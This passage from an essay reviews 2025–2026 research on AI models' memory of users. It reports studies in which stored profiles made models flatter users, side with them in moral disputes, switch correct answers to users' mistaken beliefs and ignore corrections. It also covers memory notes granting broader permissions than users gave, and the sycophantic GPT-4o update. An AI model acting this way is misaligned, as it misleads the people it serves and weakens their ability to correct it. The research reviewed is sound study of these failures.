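*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants use memories where they don't belong. It distinguishes three kinds of over-personalisation: *irrelevance*, where the assistant brings up personal details that have nothing to do with the question; *repetition*, where it keeps using the same details, so its answers to different questions come out much alike; and *sycophancy*.

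The researchers took long, multi-session conversations from an existing dataset and used a model to summarise what 20 speakers had revealed about themselves. A model then wrote questions meant to elicit over-personalised answers. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer doesn't mention cooking. Some questions are harder because they are close to the user's interests but not about the user. At least two people reviewed each of the 1,700 test items.

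Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four kinds of memory. One of these, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up relevant passages from old conversations, while the other three first process conversations into memories. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The overall scores include sycophancy.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini, unrelated questions | GPT-4o mini, tempting questions | GPT-4o mini, repetition | GPT-4o mini, overall | Gemini 2.5 Flash, overall |
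|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 83.1 | 70.6 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 33.1 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61 percent across all the models, and the more elaborate systems generally did worse than simple retrieval. The no-memory baseline in the first row isn't a realistic alternative, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up her hobbies. The differences between memory systems are more useful, and suggest that condensing someone into a profile makes it harder to leave the profile out of an answer.

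The repetition score is also hard to interpret. It measures how similar the answers are, so an assistant could lose points for consistently writing in the style a user had asked for.

The researchers identify two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention is a number inside the model that partly determines how much one piece of text affects the next word. The greater attention to memory suggests, but doesn't prove, that the memory caused the bad answer.

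Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The more effective ones improved scores by up to 20 percent but often made the assistant worse at recalling things it needed, by up to 8.5 percent. The others preserved recall but improved scores by at most 6.7 percent. The tests used invented questions, single replies and models that are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current products. The trade-off is likely to remain, because an assistant that uses memory more sparingly will sometimes leave out something useful.

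### Asking an assistant to rely on memory less

How much an assistant should rely on memory depends on the task as well as the user. A researcher might want an assistant to follow every earlier decision when it updates her project plan, but later want it to review the same plan without relying on those decisions. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Memory Usage*, tested whether users could get this by asking. They simulated long research and tutoring projects and had a model rate how much each answer relied on memory, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (closely).

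GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller Qwen models mostly scored 4 or 5, even when instructed to rely on memory as little as possible. This complicates the view that explicit instructions should come first. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a request to ignore the old plan should override anything in memory, but the old plan can still affect the answer because it is in the model's context.

Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen models to match the requested level. The larger model's average error fell from 1.57 points to 1.13, compared with 1.40 for the untrained model with detailed written instructions. In a small check, people agreed 77 percent of the time about which of two answers should have relied more on memory, against 65 percent with the instructions alone. But hiding some of the memories worked almost as well as training. A model used to compare the two methods selected the trained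 version's answers 52 percent of the time, though the gap was wider for the smaller Qwen model. For a user who wants a fresh opinion, leaving out the old plan may be the simplest solution.

The paper doesn't show how much reliance on memory people want, because a model wrote the users' requests. *Before Bringing It Up* has a small real example of a companion putting a stored preference ahead of what the user had just said. A participant told her companion that she wanted an iced drink to cool down, and in its next message it reminded her not to have anything cold.

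### Which evidence failed

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, describes a similar experience in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*. He told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a trip it was planning. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested the divorce might be stretching him thin. When he complained about work, it blamed the divorce again. He told it to stop bringing up the subject, but it "wouldn't let go of it".

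His explicit statement was accurate, and he wanted the chatbot to use it for the trip. The chatbot went wrong when it inferred that his divorce explained his other problems. He corrected it clearly, but the correction failed too. A rule that assistants should store only what users explicitly say would not have prevented this, because he had explicitly mentioned the divorce. A note limited to trip planning, such as "when planning trips, leave out his wife", might have prevented it.

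The same article describes a parent who asks about ADHD symptoms for a child. Weeks later, the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors its answer to attention problems it infers the parent has. The article offers this as an illustration and doesn't name anyone it happened to. The inference fails because the parent was asking on behalf of someone else, as people often do. The chatbot could have avoided the mistake by storing "asked about ADHD for a child", or by storing nothing if the parent had not said who the question was for.

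In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a mistaken inference from behaviour alone. Gemini might infer that a man loves golf from hundreds of photos of him at a golf course, when he goes there for his son, whom he loves. The photos are strong evidence that he spends time at golf courses, but hundreds more would not reveal why. Gemini would have misjudged what he was choosing, much like the robot that wrongly inferred that a shopper had compared two packets of peanuts when she had seen only one.

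Woodward's remedy is for the man to tell Gemini, "I don't like golf." This is true, but it could lead Gemini to leave golf out of a weekend it was planning for him and his son, which would not be what he wanted. "I go to watch my son" would be a better correction because it gives the reason he goes, but users can't be expected to know that giving a reason helps.

### Whether people can fix the mistakes

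An obvious reply is that people like personalisation and can correct the errors. There is good evidence that they like it. Woodward, who has a product to promote, calls connecting Gemini to Google's apps a "top user request", but people in independent interviews by Zhang and colleagues also liked not having to repeat themselves. Even Del Rosario values a chatbot that knows his children need car seats, and says it "feels good to be seen". A fair comparison has to count these benefits as well as the irritating replies.

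The second part is weaker. Products offer controls. Gemini's connections to other apps, for example, are off until the user turns them on, and she can start a chat without personalisation. But a control helps only if she knows something is wrong, finds the control and gets the assistant to respect her correction.

Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation, and one was unsure whether it had a memory at all. People who believe this have no reason to look for a list of stored preferences. The Hindustan Times article also says, without giving figures, that many users don't know about the controls or never check them. In Dash and colleagues' audit, only 25 of the 80 participants had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. That count leaves out people who edited their memories on the settings page, so it only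 roughly indicates how many use the controls.

Those who do act often choose drastic measures. Del Rosario now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in the same article, turned memory off so that he would know exactly what was shaping the chatbot's answers, but he also lost anything useful it might have remembered. *What should AI forget?* (2026) plausibly suggests that people rarely use finer controls because they have to correct the chatbot's memories one at a time.

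Corrections can also fail. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) includes overlooked corrections in Google's own list of known problems. For example, a user might say that he doesn't usually eat steak and still get another steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google deserves credit for disclosing this, but the problem makes "you can just tell it" a less convincing answer to worries about wrong preferences. How well that answer holds up depends on what share of wrong preferences users eventually find and fix, which none of these sources shows.

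### A trial that could settle the matter

A company could compare ways of handling inferred preferences in a six-month randomised trial with a few thousand volunteers. The assistant would store inferred preferences silently for one group, store them with a short notice and an undo button for a second, and ask before storing them for a third. For a fourth group, it would store only what users told it to. The researchers would assign each account to a single group, because users may answer the tenth question in a week more carelessly than the first.

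To test whether the assistant used preferences in the right place, it would occasionally write two answers to the same request, one with a stored preference and one without. The user would choose between them without knowing which one used the preference. The researchers would also record how often the assistant used each preference before the user changed or deleted it.

At the end of the trial, users would review a sample of their stored preferences alongside the original conversations. They would say whether each was true, whether they wanted the assistant to have it, and where it should apply. This would show how many wrong preferences had survived in each group and how many times the others were used before people noticed them. In the earlier example of a preference used fifty times, storing a guess silently was slightly better than asking, provided the user would notice and fix a mistake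 within seven uses. The trial would show how often real users fix mistakes that quickly.

The review would have to wait until the end of the study, because people who checked their saved memories every month would soon become unusually good at finding mistakes. The researchers should also recruit many people who have never opened the memory page, since they depend most on the assistant's memories being accurate.

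## Whether remembering a user makes an assistant more sycophantic

Suppose the user in the bullet-point example asks whether a letter to a client is too blunt. Her assistant remembers that she likes plain prose and that she took criticism badly last month. It can reasonably use both memories to word its answer. But if the memory of her reaction leads it to tell her that an overly blunt letter is fine, it has adapted its judgement as well as its style, and she may lose the client.

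If the letter is fine, the assistant should say so, and its agreement isn't sycophantic. Researchers who count every "yes" as sycophancy will therefore overestimate it. The studies of memory and sycophancy count quite different things, so their percentages need careful comparison.

### Personal advice

The best-known study on real users' data is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected two weeks of conversations between 38 American college students and a chatbot, then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided the person asking was in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as *agreement sycophancy* if it didn't suggest the user had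 done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
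| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The "+45%" given for Gemini in the paper's abstract is a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30 percent to roughly 75 percent, the largest of the five. GPT 5.1, the newest model, showed no significant change with either kind of context, although it failed to suggest any fault in 41 percent of its answers without context.

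In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, so the amount of information about the student can't be the main cause. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more. They also found that unrelated text that didn't describe any particular person raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38 percent of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

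Because the user was at fault in every scenario, the study can't show whether the models became worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient with everyone. A more lenient assistant would still give good advice to people who had behaved well.

The researchers tested *perspective sycophancy* separately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the answers matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference overall. But when a student said the model had inferred their politics very accurately, ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing.

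This is less clearly a fault, because the models had to pick one policy, and picking one the student would like involves no false claim. But the student, like the committed Democrat in OpenAI's example, may mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one.

### What happens when a system extracts memories

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published two papers on the subject in 2026. Its blog post about them, *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), highlights a 25-fold increase in sycophancy reported in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026).

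Their test, MIST, uses 598 questions about science, medicine and morals. For each question, one model played a user with a mistaken belief and another played an assistant that politely corrected the user, who kept disagreeing. The researchers then put the question to a third model, along with either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without this context switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the rates for the moral questions.

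| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The 25-fold increase occurred in Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Mem0, and it is so large partly because the starting rate was so low. On the science and medical questions, rates ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percent with the whole conversation and from 2.8 to 14.4 percent with memories. One combination, MiniMax with MemOS, did slightly better on these questions than MiniMax with the whole conversation. So stored memories did far more harm on moral questions than on questions with a textbook answer.

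The likely reason is that extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's reply. A later model then receives the user's belief with no sign that anyone disagreed. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the original assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or firmly challenged it (42.1 percent). With Zep, which stores both sides, the rate was 24.8 percent when the assistant had supported the mistake and 15.7 percent when it had challenged it. When the user eventually admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent, presumably because the admission came from the user and was therefore kept.

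Bensal and colleagues also tested cases in which the user was right about a question the model had got wrong. On moral questions, the earlier conversation or the memories from it led the models to correct themselves 72 to 87 percent of the time. These corrections are useful, but they suggest that the models gave weight to the user's view without checking it very well.

Zep, whose product did best of the three, disputes the test in *Sycophancy is a design choice*, which responds mainly to an earlier workshop version of the paper. Its best argument is that the researchers used prompts instructing models to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". The vendors had written those prompts for recall tests, where the memories contain the right answer. When a model given that instruction repeats the user's mistake, it is partly just following the instruction.

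The later version of the paper helps to settle this by reporting average sycophancy on the moral questions for each combination of prompt and context.

| What the model saw | With a minimal prompt | With the memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Zep is partly right, because the memory prompt raised sycophancy by about 9 points even when the model was given the whole conversation. But with a minimal prompt, extracted memories produced more than twice as much sycophancy as the conversation did. Zep also points out that real products supply memories alongside a live conversation, which MIST doesn't test.

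The workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* also included creative tasks, and counted how often answers relied on a stored preference. Zep objects that this measure would penalise a model for recommending a user's favourite dystopian novel when she asks for a dystopian novel. The objection to calling this bias is fair, since a user's taste is a legitimate basis for a recommendation, although she probably doesn't need to hear about a book she already loves.

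Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. Warning the model that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 percent, but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate recall test. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced sycophancy to 20.3 percent, and replacing the extracted memories with a short prose summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8 percent. The last two remedies also slightly improved recall.

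The second remedy has a serious drawback. To make Mem0 store the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, so the memories often recorded a correction as something the user believed. This reduces sycophancy by making the record of who said what less accurate. The summaries avoid this mislabelling, but the researchers had no method for updating them as conversations accumulated. The researchers present both remedies as evidence about the cause of the sycophancy and don't recommend either as a finished product.

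### Profiles that contradict the right answer

In Writer's other paper, *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about company accounts. For each question, they themselves wrote a profile of the user's beliefs, preferences or past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer. They put it in the prompt or had a tool return it, as a memory system might.

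In one test, FinanceBench, GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent of the questions correctly without a user profile, 79 percent when the profile came from a tool, and 49 percent when the profile was in the prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 87 percent or above when the user openly rejected its answer or proposed a different one. A profile of the user can apparently make a model less accurate even when open disagreement does not.

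The models' answers also rarely mentioned that the profile had influenced them. On FinanceAgent, a harder test, only 2 percent of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned this when the profile came from a tool.

Some of these errors might be reasonable personalisation. If an analyst's profile records that she leaves one-off costs out of profit, she may want a figure that excludes them. The researchers would still count that figure as wrong if it differed from the reference answer. The assistant could avoid the problem by giving both figures and saying which one follows her method.

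### The Meta study

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) address this difficulty in a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by deciding in advance whether agreement would be justified. They define sycophancy as *inappropriate agreement*, meaning endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from an assistant talking to a particular invented user. The messages concern facts, moral questions, the user's beliefs about herself, her work, or the nature of AI. They vary in stakes and in how open the user seems to disagreement, and they use tactics such as flattery, hostility and appeals to authority. The researchers labelled each claim beforehand, for example as false, contested or impossible to verify. A model graded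 each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In a check on 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time.

Fourteen models answered the messages with different material in front of them. This table gives the average change from having no personal context.

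| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Her profile, then a long conversation with her | +3.53 |
| Her profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science, maths and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

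All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the user's profile came directly before her message, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was no smaller when a mistake would matter more, at 6.99 points for high-stakes messages and 6.94 for medium-stakes ones.

Users' attitudes made a bigger difference than their profiles. Without any personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent from users who seemed open to it. If an assistant stored a note that a user hates being contradicted, that effect might carry into every later conversation, although the researchers didn't test this.

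It is still uncertain how much the details of a profile matter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 57.8 percent of sycophantic cases involved questions on which at least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy. Only 5.5 percent involved questions on which a quarter or fewer did. This suggests that almost any profile can lead to sycophancy, whereas Meta found that someone else's profile had little effect. The two results may be compatible, because a question that gets a sycophantic answer without a profile would also get one with most profiles.

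### Why the Meta figure is so much smaller

The 7-point rise in the Meta study seems to contradict the 45-point rise in the study of students. The figures differ partly because 7 is an average over 14 models and 45 is the highest of five. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and no model in the Meta study rose by more than 21.4 points, so Gemini's rise must have been at least twice as large in the study of students.

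The tasks probably account for much of the remaining difference. Jain and colleagues asked only about personal conflicts in which the user was at fault, and limited the models to 75 words. A model that used those words to sympathise would count as sycophantic. SycoDrift includes many factual claims, which models may dispute more readily, and it doesn't penalise justified agreement.

The profiles also differed. The students' profiles came from two weeks of real conversation and included an instruction to personalise the answer, while Meta's were single paragraphs about invented people. Running both kinds of profile on both sets of questions would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to treat the smaller figure as a correction of the larger one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that their figure measures sensitivity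 within their test and isn't an estimate of how often real assistants behave this way.

### When a request about tone changes a verdict

Most of these experiments gave models a user's opinions or identity. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a request about tone could have a similar effect. In one condition, a user described something painful, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness. In another, the user was frustrated that reassuring feedback had missed errors and caused a setback. Five Claude models wrote their own memory notes about these conversations and then, in new sessions, judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems.

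After the requests for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3 percent of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0 percent without a note. It preferred the weaker of two poems in 55 percent of pairs when the user had supposedly written that poem, up from 21 percent. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, missed 24.2 percent of the fallacies in users' arguments, up from 18.7 percent.

The notes about rigour had a larger effect in the opposite direction. With them, Fable 5 reported flaws in 53.9 percent of sound arguments and Claude Sonnet 5 in 64.5 percent. Without notes, none of the five models did so more than 4 percent of the time. Telling an assistant to be more critical is therefore a poor way to reduce sycophancy, because advising a user to rewrite a sound paragraph also serves them badly.

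The content of the notes explains part of this. About 48 percent of those written after a request for kindness, and 92 percent of those written after a request for rigour, contained an explicit rule about how to evaluate the user's work. The users in the first group had asked for comfort after a bad day, but the models turned this into a lasting rule for judging their work. Similarly, when users told the models to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, 93 percent of the notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given.

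### Why approval is weak evidence

An assistant that adapts to a user is likely to learn from her approval, because approval is easy to collect. Whether that makes it sycophantic depends on what people approve of.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreeable answers, using three collections of human judgements that researchers use to train or rank models. In each, people had chosen between answers to the same message. The two answers were usually equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. As a share of all cases, the difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

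People often preferred agreement when the claim was true, as they should. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The researchers conclude that human feedback doesn't broadly teach models to flatter, and the overall figures support this. But Chatbot Arena also had a gap of 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, though the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So approval may be a fair guide on many subjects but a bad one when people ask a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel.

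*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that was published in *Science* in 2026, reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. According to the preprint, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

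A thumbs-up from one of those participants would be sincere, but it would encourage the assistant to keep giving advice that was making the quarrel worse. Suppose a user approves 80 percent of flattering answers and 60 percent of frank ones. Each approval is then about 1.33 times as likely if the assistant is flattering her as if it is being frank (0.8 ÷ 0.6), and ten approvals in a row are about 18 times as likely. A designer who saw only the ten approvals would probably conclude that the assistant was doing well.

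OpenAI made roughly this mistake with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

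The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because the users had responded well. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

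This was a change to the model's weights, so it affected everyone, and users' complaints helped OpenAI notice within days. If an assistant becomes more flattering to one person because of its notes about her, no one else sees it. She is also the person least likely to complain, if the participants in the *Science* study are typical.

OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments provide some evidence of one, since a profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models that Meta tested. However, these experiments used researchers' own profiles, not the memories that ChatGPT stores.

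Replacing users' ratings with an AI grader doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the rules favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers chose values that seemed likely to produce it, but it shows that a grader can reward agreement without anyone intending it to.

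### What should adapt and what shouldn't

One proposal is to let an assistant adapt its format, tone and level of detail to a user, but not its statements of fact, its assessments or its warnings about risk. OpenAI's Model Spec draws a similar line between style and objectivity. The assistant in the bullet-point example could store "client letters: no bullet points" and "prefers criticism gently worded", but nothing that made it more likely to say a letter was fine.

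Better evidence about what a user wants doesn't prevent sycophancy, so all four views on lasting adaptation need a limit of this kind on what the assistant may change, whatever evidence they accept. The requests for kindness in *The Memory Trap* were explicit, and a user could sincerely say yes if the assistant asked, "Should I be more encouraging about your work?" A user who deletes a warning from three client letters has given the assistant clear edits to learn from, but it shouldn't conclude that it can leave warnings out of its advice to her.

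The first objection is that a good assessment often depends on the person. Someone who values predictable hours should get different advice about a job offer from someone who wants to travel, and a peanut allergy changes which dinner is safe. The proposal can allow this if it distinguishes facts like these, which change what is true or advisable for the user, from facts about what she would like to hear, such as a dislike of bad news.

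The objection that tone and detail affect the message is harder to answer. If a user likes three-sentence answers and the warning would be the fourth sentence, an assistant that adapts only its length will still leave her uninformed. "You might want to glance at the completion date" is a gentle way to say that the date is wrong, but she could easily read it as a suggestion to proofread. The assistant should therefore adapt its style only as far as it can without changing what she understands about the facts and the risk. This rule is vaguer than "tone may change", and an assistant will sometimes misjudge how to apply it.

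Some people would also object that personal advice is never neutral to begin with. The Reddit readers who judged that ten people had behaved badly were applying their own customs, and a user from a different sort of family might reasonably disagree with them. Jain and colleagues accept that reflecting a user's perspective can be helpful in personal advice, but consider it inappropriate in political discussions. Advice does depend on values, but that doesn't justify automatically approving of what a user did. An assistant can reason from a user's belief in loyalty to her family and still tell her that she let her brother down.

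Even if the line is in the right place, current models may not be able to keep to it. A note that says only "be gentle" can still influence a verdict, because the model reads the note and the work together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. An assistant could go further by assessing the letter without access to her profile, then using the profile to decide how to word the result. None of these studies tested this. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove biased preferences before GPT-5.2 answered the financial questions. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 67 percent, still well below the original 87, partly because the second model had trouble recognising preferences about technical matters.

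The two-step method would also hide facts that should affect the assessment. An assistant that judged a dinner plan without the user's profile wouldn't know about her allergy. It would need to see the note about her allergy but not the one saying she is proud of her cooking. That works only if its memory stores her circumstances separately from her feelings and opinions.
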